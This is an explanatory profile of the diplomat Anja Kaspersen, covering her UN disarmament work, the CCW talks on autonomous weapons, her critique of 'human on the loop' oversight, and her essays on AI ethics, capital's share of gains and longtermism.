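# Anja Kaspersen on AI, disarmament and international security governance

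## Who is Anja Kaspersen, and what did her work in Geneva involve?

Anja Kaspersen is a Norwegian former diplomat who writes about artificial intelligence (AI), war and international institutions. In the late 2010s she directed the Geneva branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), and she now works for the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an engineering body that also writes technical standards. Her best-known arguments came after she left the UN, and she made most of them with co-authors. She and the ethicist Wendell Wallach argued that the many ethical principles for AI have changed little in practice. She, Wallach and others proposed an international body to collect and publish facts about AI systems. She and the researcher Kobi Leins attacked the phrase "human on the loop", which describes a person who supervises a machine and may step in. Her own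 idea is "governance middleware", meaning interim bodies and tools that connect existing AI rules until states agree on binding ones.

### Norway, Davos and the Red Cross

According to *Anja Kaspersen*, a speaker biography from the machine-learning conference AMLD, Kaspersen began her career in the retail, transport and mobility industry. She later directed the UN programme at the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, a research institute in Oslo, and worked for the UN on peacekeeping and for the European Union on elections. For the Norwegian government, she oversaw national security business and directed multidimensional peace operations, in which soldiers work beside police and civil administrators. The World Economic Forum's profile page, *Anja Kaspersen*, also lists work on oceans governance and regional cooperation.

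The record of these years is thin, and neither biography gives dates for her diplomatic posts. AMLD calls her "instrumental" in a Norwegian partnership with ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, but such wording is common in speaker biographies.

She then joined the World Economic Forum, the Geneva foundation that runs the yearly Davos meeting of business and political leaders. She was its senior director for geopolitics and international security and sat on its executive committee. AMLD credits her with leading the Forum's work on subjects including the Arctic, geo-economics, cyber security and new technologies. While there, she also wrote essays on how technology would change war.

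By December 2016 she had moved to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral organisation that helps victims of armed conflict and promotes international humanitarian law. This law limits how wars may be fought and protects people who are not fighting. As head of strategic engagement and new technologies, she worked on digital transformation, cyber and data security, and AI. Her fullest statement from that job is the ICRC's *The digital transformation of the humanitarian sector* (2016), which she wrote with Charlotte Lindsey-Curtet, the organisation's director of communication and information management.

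The essay is about data much more than weapons. Kaspersen and Lindsey-Curtet expected refugees with smartphones to become easier to reach and help, but they also described what could go wrong. In one scenario, a hungry refugee gives iris scans and fingerprints in exchange for food. Years later, the country where the refugee now lives passes a law claiming jurisdiction over the aid agency's cloud storage, and its security services can use one fingerprint to find out the refugee's ethnicity, immigration status and movements. In another, someone hacks an aid worker's phone and tracks it to a house, which a drone strike destroys the next day. They also imagined a hostile party hacking a platform for citizens' reports to give a false picture of who was attacking whom.

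These cases are invented, but Kaspersen and Lindsey-Curtet pointed to a 2013 report by the campaign group Privacy International for real ones. Their explanation of why agencies were slow to act holds up better today than the scenarios. They said that donors wanted efficiency and did not press for data protection, and that agencies had good reason to keep quiet about hacks to protect their reputations. They called for more discussion of global standards for collecting, sharing and storing data in a crisis.

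### The Conference on Disarmament

AMLD lists her at UNODA "since 2017", which is compatible with the Red Cross post. The ICRC essay came out on 5 December 2016, so if AMLD is right, she changed jobs in 2017 and may well have spent part of that year at the ICRC. She was in the UN post by 9 April 2018, when she addressed a meeting on autonomous weapons as director. She still held it in late August 2019, the date of a group photograph in International Gender Champions' *For the first time in history four women lead disarmament affairs* (2019). By 2021, the Stavros Niarchos Foundation's *Anja Kaspersen* described her as a former director. Since she co-founded her next project in 2020, she probably left the UN in late 2019 or in 2020.

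In its annual report for 2019, UN Geneva, the UN's office in the city, lists her as both director of UNODA in Geneva and deputy secretary-general of the Conference on Disarmament. In practice, the two posts go together. The head of UN Geneva is also the Conference's secretary-general, UNODA's Geneva branch acts as the Conference's secretariat, and the head of the branch is the deputy secretary-general. *Conference on Disarmament (CD)*, a reference page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, lists a later official, Carolyne-Mélanie Régimbal, in both posts.

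The Conference is the standing forum in Geneva where states negotiate multilateral disarmament treaties. It dates from 1979 and has 65 members. Together with its predecessors, it produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons and, in 1996, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The UN funds and staffs it, but the members set their own agenda and rules. The most important rule is consensus, which means that nothing passes if a single member objects.

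The consensus rule applies to procedure as well as to treaties, and the Conference gets stuck on procedure. Members have to agree on a programme of work before they can negotiate anything. Between August 1996, when they finished negotiating the test-ban treaty, and 2022, they agreed on one only in 1998 and 2009, according to NTI. The candidate topics are well known: a ban on producing fissile material for bombs, nuclear disarmament, preventing an arms race in space, and guarantees that nuclear powers will not threaten states without nuclear weapons. But governments rank these differently, and some will let one advance only if another does too, which is enough to block all of them under a consensus rule. Smaller matters can also hold up a text. In May 2022 the United Kingdom, backed by 16 other countries, refused to support a draft without an Australian amendment that would write women into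 its procedural language.

The 2018 session, which fell in Kaspersen's time, was typical. Its first president, Ravinatha Aryasinha of Sri Lanka, opened it by describing a "two-decade long impasse" (UN Geneva, 2018). The presidency then passed every four weeks to the next country in line (Sweden, Switzerland, Syria, Tunisia, Turkey). UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Closes Its 2018 Session* (2018) reports that the members adopted a procedural report by consensus in September. Things had not improved by February 2024, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke of "total deadlock" and called for urgent reform.

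A secretariat prepares documents, arranges meetings and advises whoever holds the presidency, but it has no vote. It would therefore be unfair to blame Kaspersen for the impasse, which was not hers to resolve. There is also no breakthrough to credit her with.

Most of her recorded statements from those years are also somebody else's text. UNODA's *High Representative Statements (2018)* lists five occasions that year on which she spoke for Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs: two sessions on autonomous weapons, the annual meetings of two weapons treaties, and an EU conference. Those speeches are good evidence of the UN's position but not of her own. She speaks for herself in a short pledge in *Anja Kaspersen*, on the website of International Gender Champions, a network of senior officials. Besides backing equal participation of women and men, she promised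 to "bridge the gaps between disarmament policy and emerging fields" such as science and technology.

### The weapons convention and the law of war

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have discussed such weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), rather than in the Conference on Disarmament. The two are easy to confuse because both hold meetings in Geneva and both depended on Kaspersen's office for support. The Conference is a forum for negotiating treaties, while the CCW is itself a treaty, with five protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, because they strike civilians indiscriminately or make soldiers suffer needlessly. Its member states meet regularly and can add a protocol if they all agree.

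The CCW is one part of international humanitarian law, which covers far more than specific weapons. Whatever weapons it uses, an army must distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions before it attacks. These rules apply to new weapons without a new treaty. The ICRC says in the Geneva Internet Platform's *International Committee of the Red Cross* that an army must use any new technology of warfare within the existing rules, and that the technology must be capable of such use. Much of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about whether the existing rules are enough.

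CCW members have had a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons since 2016. Kaspersen addressed the opening of both its 2018 sessions, on 9 April and 27 August, and her staff served as its secretaries. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) is therefore a fair guide to the debate around her. Under their chair, Amandeep Singh Gill of India, the states affirmed ten possible guiding principles. One is that humanitarian law applies in full to autonomous weapons. Another is that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use a weapon, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. A third is that policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology.

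The group also marked out six points at which people and machine meet:

- political direction before development starts
- research and development
- testing, evaluation and certification
- deployment, training, and command and control
- use, including the power to abort
- assessment after use

This matters for the later argument about human control because it extends the question to a weapon's whole life, and most of the decisions are made at times other than the moment of firing.

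The states disagreed widely about what to do next. Some wanted to negotiate a binding treaty. Others preferred a political declaration, or practical steps such as better legal reviews of new weapons, and some thought existing law was sufficient. They had no agreed definition of the weapons, and some delegations thought they could do without one. The ten principles were "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so governments conceded nothing by affirming them.

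The expert group also works by consensus, and the wider CCW process has run into the same trouble as the Conference. In November 2026 a CCW review conference agreed to further talks but made no firm commitment, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Accounts differ on who was responsible. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the outcome to both American and Russian opposition.

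### The tools of arms control

Kaspersen's later proposals for AI borrow from tools that were routine in her Geneva office. The simplest is the declaration, in which a government states what it has or does, such as the size of a stockpile or the location of a chemical plant. Verification means somebody else checks those statements, using inspectors, satellite images or instruments. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, has an inspectorate that visits declared sites.

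The Biological Weapons Convention, the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapon, has no inspectorate. Its members rely instead on confidence-building measures, steps such as sharing information that lower mistrust between rival states. Each year they are supposed to submit forms on matters like high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks, in the hope that years of open reporting will give their rivals less to fear. Many members don't submit them, and nobody audits the forms that arrive.

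A treaty's members also gather, usually every year, at meetings of states parties to hear reports, raise doubts about one another and decide what to do next. Every few years they hold a larger review conference. According to UN Geneva's overview of its disarmament work, the UN Secretary-General's duties under the Convention on Cluster Munitions are to collect and circulate national transparency reports, help clarify questions of compliance, and convene the meetings. These duties include no power to punish anyone. The support units for the biological weapons treaty and the CCW belong to the branch that Kaspersen ran.

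### Carnegie Council and IEEE

In 2020 Kaspersen and Wallach, a scholar at Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, founded the Artificial Intelligence and Equality Initiative (AIEI) at Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a non-profit in New York. They led it together. Carnegie Council explained in the opening essay of a 2022 series that the initiative's purpose was to study the many ways AI affects equality. It used both terms broadly. AI included machine learning and language systems, and equality could be economic, political or a matter of opportunity.

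The AIEI was as concerned about power as about bias. On the initiative's page, Carnegie Council described growing monopolies of proprietary data that strengthen "digital elites", and said that knowledge of how to govern these systems lags far behind. It also acknowledged that some uses of AI might reduce inequality. The AIEI presented itself as a forum for people who have to decide whether and how to deploy AI. It had a board of advisers, but in spring 2024 the page named only Wallach and Kaspersen as its team. It produced essays, events, a podcast and a 2023 submission to the UN's technology envoy.

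Kaspersen was usually the interviewer on the podcast, so an opinion from an episode often belongs to the guest and is easy to misattribute to her. Her guests included the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and Elisabet Haugsbø, president of a Norwegian technology union. Two of the three episodes Kaspersen hosted in June and July 2024 dealt with military AI.

One of those, a conversation with the defence analyst Paul Scharre on 24 July 2024, helps to date her departure from Carnegie Council. It is the first item in the list of work on an older version of her Council page, which describes her as a senior fellow. The newer version, Carnegie Council's *Anja Kaspersen*, describes her as a former one. The Council doesn't say when she left, so we know only that it was after July 2024. Wallach, who was still a fellow in spring 2024, is now a former fellow too. The Kofi Annan Foundation's *Anja Kaspersen*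 still describes her as a Carnegie fellow.

According to her World Economic Forum profile, the most recent one, she is now a director for global markets development, frontier issues and critical technologies at IEEE and its standards association. She also sits on Interpol's ethics committee and a UN working group on data governance, advises the Kofi Annan Foundation on digital technology and democracy, and is an executive in residence at New York University. By spring 2024 she held both the IEEE job and the Carnegie fellowship. Her IEEE job is relevant when she recommends technical standards as a way to govern AI, because IEEE writes such standards.

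## What does she say about military AI and human control of weapons?

Kaspersen formed many of her views on military AI before she went to the UN. She published them in 2016 in two essays for the World Economic Forum, mostly about rivalry between states and the spread of cheap technology. The essays discuss the person supervising the weapon in about a paragraph. Five years later, she and Kobi Leins wrote her most combative essay about that person.

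### The 2016 essays

Kaspersen argued in *We're on the brink of an artificial intelligence arms race* (June 2016) that AI could do great harm long before anyone built a superintelligence. She imagined a quadcopter drone with a gun, a good camera and face-recognition software, which could fly over a crowd and shoot particular people on sight. Building one would take little more than the technology available then.

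Her evidence for an arms race was fairly thin. She pointed to heavy American and Chinese investment, a Russian humanoid robot and the American "third offset" strategy, a plan to stay ahead through technology. She had a better argument for why such a race would be less stable than the Cold War. Companies were ahead of armies in much of the relevant technology, so anyone could buy it. They were also hiring away the engineers armies needed to test weapons. A responsible army might hold back a weapon that was only 80 percent ready, but a terrorist group might not, so the least careful groups could well be the first to use these weapons.

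To curb the race, Kaspersen asked for a global platform on which governments and companies would monitor new technologies and make recommendations about their effects on security. Inventors would be open about what their inventions could do, even if they did not intend them as weapons. The platform would also collect knowledge and explain AI to officials. She leaned towards what Wallach and the legal scholar Gary Marchant called soft governance, such as laboratory standards, certification and insurance policies, because laws are slow and apply only within national borders. She accepted that soft rules are hard to enforce and that states would still need binding laws to prevent serious harm.

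These measures are too weak for the danger she described. The terrorist group with the unfinished drone will not join a platform, and she acknowledged that restrictions are even harder to enforce when the "weapon" is software. The measures might give governments earlier warning, which is useful but falls well short of curbing an arms race. She later became more careful with the term "arms race". In *AI & Warfare* (2024), a Carnegie Council podcast conversation with Paul Scharre, she said that the contest to lead in AI might not be a classical escalating race, though it had an element of that.

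In November 2016 Kaspersen, Eide and Shetler-Jones, in *10 trends for the future of warfare*, took a wider view. Espen Barth Eide is now Norway's foreign minister, and Philip Shetler-Jones worked on international security at the Forum. They thought that AI might affect war most through society. Social media could radicalise people in closed groups, for example, and automation could leave young people without work and ready to follow leaders who blame a foreign enemy. But most of their trends are about weapons and strategy, and these bear most directly on AI:

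- Remote killing may make war seem easier, because the attacking society risks fewer of its own people. This safety can be an illusion, since an enemy who cannot win on the battlefield has more reason to attack civilians.
- Machines make decisions faster than people can follow, and new weapons appear faster than rivals can assess them. A government may misjudge the balance of power and stumble into a war.
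- A state that leads in AI but expects to lose its lead has a reason to use it now.
- Nuclear deterrence depends on submarines that would survive a first strike and retaliate. If swarms of undersea drones could find and disable them, striking first might look safe.
- Experts disagree about whether autonomous weapons favour the attacker or the defender. States therefore cannot tell who would gain from a ban, which makes them reluctant to agree to one.
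- Cheap technology reaches small states and armed groups. When nobody can tell who sent a drone, a conflict can escalate by mistake.
- Governments can argue that terrorists will get a technology anyway, so they must weaponise it themselves to prepare a defence. Appeals to necessity of this kind have often overcome legal and moral limits.

These mechanisms are plausible, but the essay gives little evidence of how strong they are, and some could have the opposite effect. For example, uncertainty about a rival's weapons might make a government more cautious. The last trend is also hard to reconcile with arms control. Kaspersen and colleagues wrote that history suggests any technology will eventually become a weapon, yet most states have renounced biological weapons by treaty. By 2024 Kaspersen herself was complaining to Scharre about "tech-deterministic narratives".

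### The case against the "human on the loop"

A human "in the loop" must approve each action, while one "on the loop" only supervises. Kaspersen already had doubts about supervision alone in June 2016, noting that people testing self-driving cars struggled to stay alert. She also cited DeepMind and Oxford researchers who had worked on a "big red button" for interrupting an AI and were unsure whether every algorithm could be made safe to interrupt.

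She and Leins, a researcher on law and new war technologies, took this much further in Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021). They argued that assuming any human in, on or near the loop can oversee a complex AI system could be disastrous. They wrote that "in the loop" was an engineering term for a person who could halt a machine, and that policymakers changed it to "on the loop" to move people further away.

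Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, traced the first published use of "human in the loop" to a 1958 US Naval Research Laboratory report. The early engineers worked on problems such as missile fire control and mostly meant a human component whose task should ideally be as simple as an amplifier's. Monitoring for safety was a secondary meaning. The earliest use of "on the loop" that Anderson and Fort found was also in a technical paper, from 2000, on touch-based devices. So policymakers did not invent "human in the loop", but Leins and Kaspersen have good reason to distrust it as a description of a safeguard.

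Their own list starts with the limits on what a supervisor can know. The "loop" includes sensors, data that is often old and poor, software, and the machinery that acts on the result, and no single person understands all of it. Few people can review running code, and fewer still have the security clearance to review it on a military system. Both points are also true of an airliner, but a pilot only needs to know what the autopilot will do in given conditions and how to switch it off. That might be enough for a commander too if the weapon is predictable, but a weapon that uses AI may not be. In her June 2016 essay, Kaspersen quoted the roboticist Alan Winfield's warning that a system that goes on learning changes its behaviour, which probably invalidates earlier checks.

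The next objection is that supervisors get bored, and the evidence supports it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research from 1997 showing that people who monitor automation become less vigilant over time. Putting the person back in the loop doesn't solve the problem, because people who must approve many decisions start to rubber-stamp them. The book recommends using several kinds of control at once and keeping individual approval for the highest-stakes cases.

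Speed is harder to deal with because some machines act in milliseconds, before a supervisor can understand what is happening. A remote link adds network delay and leaves out information that someone on the spot would have. Training can't fix this, so the designers would have to slow the system down, or the army would have to restrict where and when it uses the system.

Leins and Kaspersen also objected to the word "human". They argued that the people with access to these systems are a narrow group with their own values, who may not understand or represent the people the systems affect. This objection is about legitimacy, so it would hold even if the supervisor never missed anything. It is hard to apply to weapons, though, because armies don't choose their operators to represent the people they are fighting.

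Finally, they predicted that automation would erode the skills needed to question it. This objection has grown stronger since 2021. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), a reviewer loses first-hand command of the work as AI takes over more of it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) makes a similar point about policing. An officer can judge whether a narrow tool's output makes sense in context. But a general-purpose system does the analysis itself, so the officer can find a mistake only by already knowing the right analysis or working it out.

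Better AI therefore makes the supervisor's job harder. It also makes one of Kaspersen's remarks look dated. In July 2024 she described these systems to Scharre as techniques for correlating information "without reasoning or contextual awareness". On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, human experts score roughly 65 percent. The World Economic Forum put the best GPT-4 result at 39 percent in late 2023 and the leading model at about 94 percent in 2026. GPQA doesn't measure performance in combat, but these results make "without reasoning" hard to defend.

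Leins and Kaspersen would instead start by asking whether automation is the right choice for the problem, and whether it is lawful and ethical. They would then involve experts from several disciplines throughout the system's life. On the Carnegie Council podcast in June 2024 with Heather Roff, a researcher on military ethics, Kaspersen said that buyers forget to ask what problem they have and whether it needs AI, and that most procurement officers don't understand the techniques in the products they buy. She also called the shortage of people trained to operate and maintain such systems a serious security threat.

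This is good advice for a ministry buying software, but it leaves more unresolved for an army that needs to shoot down missiles too fast for human gunners. The army will say that their speed makes automation the right choice, and it will still have to decide what its human supervisors should do.

### Stanislav Petrov in 1983

Leins and Kaspersen's main example is Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre in September 1983 when its satellite system reported American missile launches. He correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned and reported a false alarm. Leins and Kaspersen contrasted the 30 minutes he had with the milliseconds in which machines now decide, and doubted that anyone today would have the power to do what he did.

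The 30 minutes is misleading because it is roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile, and the whole Soviet chain of command had to share it. Petrov later said he decided in about five minutes. He thought a real American attack would involve far more than the five missiles on his screen, he knew the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He also admitted he was partly guessing.

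Petrov's job was to warn the leadership, not to override a weapon, and the computer could not launch anything by itself. This made him a human in the loop, which matters more than the number of minutes available. If he had frozen, Soviet missiles would not have launched unless other people decided to fire them, whereas an autonomous weapon's attack goes ahead if its supervisor freezes.

So the case is an example of human control succeeding under fairly good conditions. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions from earlier research for effective oversight: the overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene, and share the aims of the oversight. Petrov met all four, at least as far as his report was concerned. But this is only one case, and it is famous because it ended well,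 so it can't show how often another officer in his position would have made the same decision.

### Is "meaningful human control" still worth demanding?

Leins and Kaspersen treated "meaningful human control" and the human on the loop as nearly the same thing. Those who want the law to require meaningful human control mean more by it. They want people to keep enough understanding of a weapon, and enough power over it, to answer for what it does. The ICRC, the best-known defender of this view, argues that the law of war places its duties on people, who must therefore judge each attack themselves.

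Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants human supervision and limits on the targets, area, duration and circumstances of use. Most of these limits apply before launch, so they don't depend on an alert operator.

On this reading, boredom and speed help identify the weapons that would fail a human control requirement, so they are not arguments against having one. If nobody can understand a weapon's behaviour or limit its effects, the rule would make it unlawful to use. Leins and Kaspersen wanted something close to this when they asked whether automation was lawful and suitable in the first place. Much of the remaining dispute is about wording, and whether a treaty can define human control strictly enough to exclude a tired operator with a stop button.

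Recent research suggests that the worry about wording is justified. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that "human in the loop" has become a label that makes a system sound safe without specifying what the person achieves, much as greenwashing makes a product sound environmentally friendly. They would rather ask what the person can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening makes any difference. Verfassungsblog (2025) similarly criticises EU technology law, where human involvement risks providing only the appearance of oversight. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes having a person in the chain of decision from having a person oversee it, two things that lawyers often equate.

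Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. Where the AI was better than the human, adding the human made the result worse. This is evidence against the idea that a supervisor would make a good targeting system more accurate. But the review was not about weapons, and the purpose of human control is to ensure that somebody is responsible as well as to improve accuracy.

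Chiodo and colleagues distinguish between a person who can only stop a machine or let it proceed and one who contributes at many stages. A person in the first role is especially prone to fatigue and misplaced trust in the machine, and may end up taking the blame for its faults. The second role makes the process easier to explain but makes it harder to say who was responsible for the outcome. A treaty that simply demanded more human involvement could therefore weaken accountability.

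Kaspersen also told Scharre in 2024 that a very precise weapon might comply with international humanitarian law and still be harmful, partly through secondary effects once armies start using it. She didn't develop the point, but it suggests that legal compliance alone would not satisfy her.

### The talks in 2026, and where she stands

The CCW review conference of November 2026 shows how hard it is to get any of this into a treaty. A majority of states backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Jurist reported that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. But the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law already covers these weapons.

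Løvold (2026), who clearly wants a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text changed during the last night. At around two in the morning, the draft would have had states "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

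The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Thöni has a point, since drafting a text goes further than discussing one, but every member can still veto the result.

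In her essays and podcasts from 2016 to 2024, Kaspersen neither clearly endorses nor clearly rejects a ban on autonomous weapons or a treaty to regulate them. In 2016 she reported that few governments supported a full ban, and she set out arguments on both sides. In 2024 she told Roff that the conventional arms-control perspective was too narrow because AI raises larger questions about who holds power. She said people had to understand those questions before they could use tools such as confidence-building measures.

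She told Scharre that earlier weapons treaties took between eight and 16 years, and that "we do not have that time when it comes to AI." CCW members first met on autonomous weapons in 2014, so by the end of the new mandate they will have been talking for 14 years. Her complaint about speed seems fair, but she didn't name a faster way to bind a state that refuses to be bound. She thought the diplomacy lacked a steady dialogue with scientists, at a time when diplomats understood less and less of the technology.

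## Why does she think AI ethics is failing?

Companies, governments and universities wrote many ethical principles for AI in the years before 2021. Kaspersen and Wallach thought these had achieved very little, and tried to explain why in *Why Are We Failing at the Ethics of AI?* (2021), an essay for Carnegie Council's AIEI. They mostly blamed the quality of the discussion. In two later essays they put more of the blame on money and power.

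### Three causes of failure

Their first complaint was that ethics discussions focused too narrowly on developing and deploying AI systems, although many problems arise earlier, when people are still deciding what to build. If a city wants software to predict which parents will neglect their children, a review at deployment can check the error rate. But by then somebody has already decided that old welfare records are a fair measure of neglect, and that prediction is what these families need.

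Narrow discussion also makes "ethics washing" possible, in which an organisation deals with some ethical questions and ignores more fundamental ones. This falsely reassures people that the problem is under control, which helps to justify carrying on. The charge is easy to overuse because every review leaves something out, but Kaspersen and Wallach suggested a way to judge. Every choice involves trade-offs, so an organisation should afterwards deal with whatever its choice failed to accommodate. If it lists the trade-offs and then forgets about them, it is ethics washing.

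Their second complaint was that talk had not led to action. They said rules were unclear or missing, and a few people made the important decisions in private. Those people often understood little about how AI systems work, and were "blinded by what is on offer rather than what the problem requires". A hospital with many missed appointments, for example, might buy software that predicts who will miss one, when its patients need evening hours. In 2024, Kaspersen said much the same about military procurement.

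Finally, they thought the debate was stuck in the "ivory tower". The public got its ideas about AI from science fiction, and the research that made headlines was about "far-horizon existential risks". The people most exposed to harm were the least able to take part, even when organisers had in theory included them.

These claims are plausible, but Kaspersen and Wallach offered little evidence for them in the essay. They didn't name a company that had engaged in ethics washing or a set of principles that had failed. They also treated ignorance and bad faith as one problem, though officials who misunderstand AI need better advice and companies that use ethics as cover need binding rules.

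Their recommendations were mainly for the ignorant. In January 2022 the World Economic Forum published a shorter version, *We're failing at the ethics of AI*, with more advice under each heading. They wanted people to broaden the discussion by examining every stage of a system's life and being open about the trade-offs. They told decision-makers to turn talk into action by consulting a wider range of experts, including people who understand a system's environmental impact and whether anyone can safely interrupt it. They also called for a shared language to reach the public, and a "practical and participatory ethic" that makes clear who is responsible for harm.

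This is sensible, but they didn't explain who should do it or what should happen to a company that refuses. A reader who agreed that AI ethics was all talk could fairly have said the same about this.

### The talk at CERN

Kaspersen had already made much of this argument alone in a September 2021 talk at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The published text, *Ethics and Fairness in AI* (2021), has the same definition of ethics washing, so the wording may be hers rather than Wallach's. She also used the term "AI pixie dust" for the habit of applying AI to a problem without asking what the problem requires.

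Her main addition was to argue against treating technology as beyond human control, as people often do when they discuss AI. "It is human all the way," she said, meaning that people are behind every bias and every opportunity. She also rejected the idea that technology is apolitical, a view she thought especially common among non-technical people. According to Carnegie Council's introduction to the talk, this matters to her because stories about inevitable technology serve those who want to steer it and encourage everyone else to disengage. Her 2016 essay on the future of warfare had been more fatalistic.

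She is right that inevitability is a convenient excuse. But people can make a choice together that none of them could change alone. A company that expects its rivals to build a system anyway may feel it has to build it first, and its rivals may reason the same way. Kaspersen offered CERN as a model because scientific collaboration there provides "very effective checks and balances", but CERN's physicists aren't competing to sell a product, as AI companies are.

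### The "systemic reset"

By January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Kaspersen and Wallach were writing more about who profits from AI. They argued in Carnegie Council's *Now is the Moment for a Systemic Reset of AI and Technology* (2023) that machines also replaced workers in earlier industrial revolutions, but that workers shared in the gains through better jobs and wages. Now, they wrote, "all productivity gains go to the owners of capital" whenever a job is automated. They also argued that an "oligopoly of tech leaders" controlled AI development and that the incentives favoured replacing workers over making them more capable.

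They thought two things protected this arrangement. One was what the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu and the anthropologist Gillian Tett call "social silences", subjects that people treat as taboo or don't discuss. Their examples included job losses and the erosion of privacy. People don't act to reduce risks they don't discuss. The other was the "governance invisibility cloak", a guideline that appears to address an ethical problem while letting companies ignore or bypass it. This is close to ethics washing but may be worse, since an ineffective rule can make an effective one seem unnecessary. They had little faith in legislators, who might not understand the technology and would in any case feel pressure to promote innovation.

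The obvious objection is that they never explained what the reset would consist of. They asked "What does a complete and comprehensive reset look like", then asked what kind of tax would discourage companies from replacing workers, how governments could compensate people who lose their jobs, and what limits there should be on using AI to manipulate people. These questions suggest a programme, but each needs an answer before anyone can argue about it. A tax on replacing workers, for instance, needs a definition of replacement.

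They said that ethics could be the language of the reset, which is odd because they had complained that ethics was only talk. They also called transparency and accountability "insufficient", a year after urging readers to "let transparency dictate ethics". Their proposals for an international body partly fill the gap.

### Has capital taken all the gains?

American income figures for 2026 fit the direction of their claim. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total income earned in producing the country's output, according to Commerce Department data in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that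 corporate profits reached a record share.

A second official measure supports the same conclusion. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* uses a different method, so the gap between 52.8 and 49.6 percent is not a fall from one quarter to the next. Crosby (2026) notes in *A new low for American workers* that 52.8 percent is the lowest figure in a series that began in 1947. The series stood at 63.9 percent in early 2000.

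These figures don't isolate the effect of AI. Much of the decline since 2000 came before ChatGPT, and *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low* (Sunil, 2026) points to globalisation and weaker unions as well as automation.

The figures also don't support the word "all". When labour's share falls from 63.9 to 52.8 percent, workers' total income still rises if the economy grows by more than about 21 percent, and the American economy has grown by much more than that since 2000. The fall in workers' share is still a serious complaint, but it is weaker than the one Kaspersen and Wallach made, and they gave no figures for theirs.

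### Language models and mathematics

The 2023 essay's claims about what AI can do have held up worst. Kaspersen and Wallach wrote that a large language model can return only what people have put into it, and called such models "a far cry" from artificial general intelligence, by which they meant a system with common-sense reasoning that understands what it is doing. This was a reasonable description of ChatGPT in January 2023, but the first claim was about language models in general and is now wrong.

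On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Nobody had proved it before, so the model had no existing proof to repeat. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had verified the proof. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow.

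Alpöge did much of the work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes him guiding the search from a simpler setting and crediting Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A mathematical proof, which computers can check, is also not a test of common sense. Still, anyone who argues that these models are far from general intelligence now has to explain this result, not just point out that the models learn statistical patterns.

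The essay's concern about relying on machines that nobody understands is more convincing. Alpöge did not publish a conventional paper, and TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) describes the proof as unreadable to humans. Mathematicians can still trust it because they can check it by computer, but a welfare office has no equivalent way to check a machine's decision about a family.

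Kaspersen and Wallach's argument about power also doesn't depend on AI being overrated. If anything, it gets stronger as the systems improve, because the companies that own them have more to sell and more influence. Kaspersen and Wallach would have done better to rely on this argument and drop the claims about what language models can never do.

### The case against longtermism

Kaspersen and Wallach had also written about longtermism, a philosophical movement that they thought was helping those companies. *Long-termism: An Ethical Trojan Horse* (Carnegie Council, 2022) responds to the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future*. In MacAskill's version, longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Far more people could live in the future than are alive now, so preventing human extinction would matter enormously.

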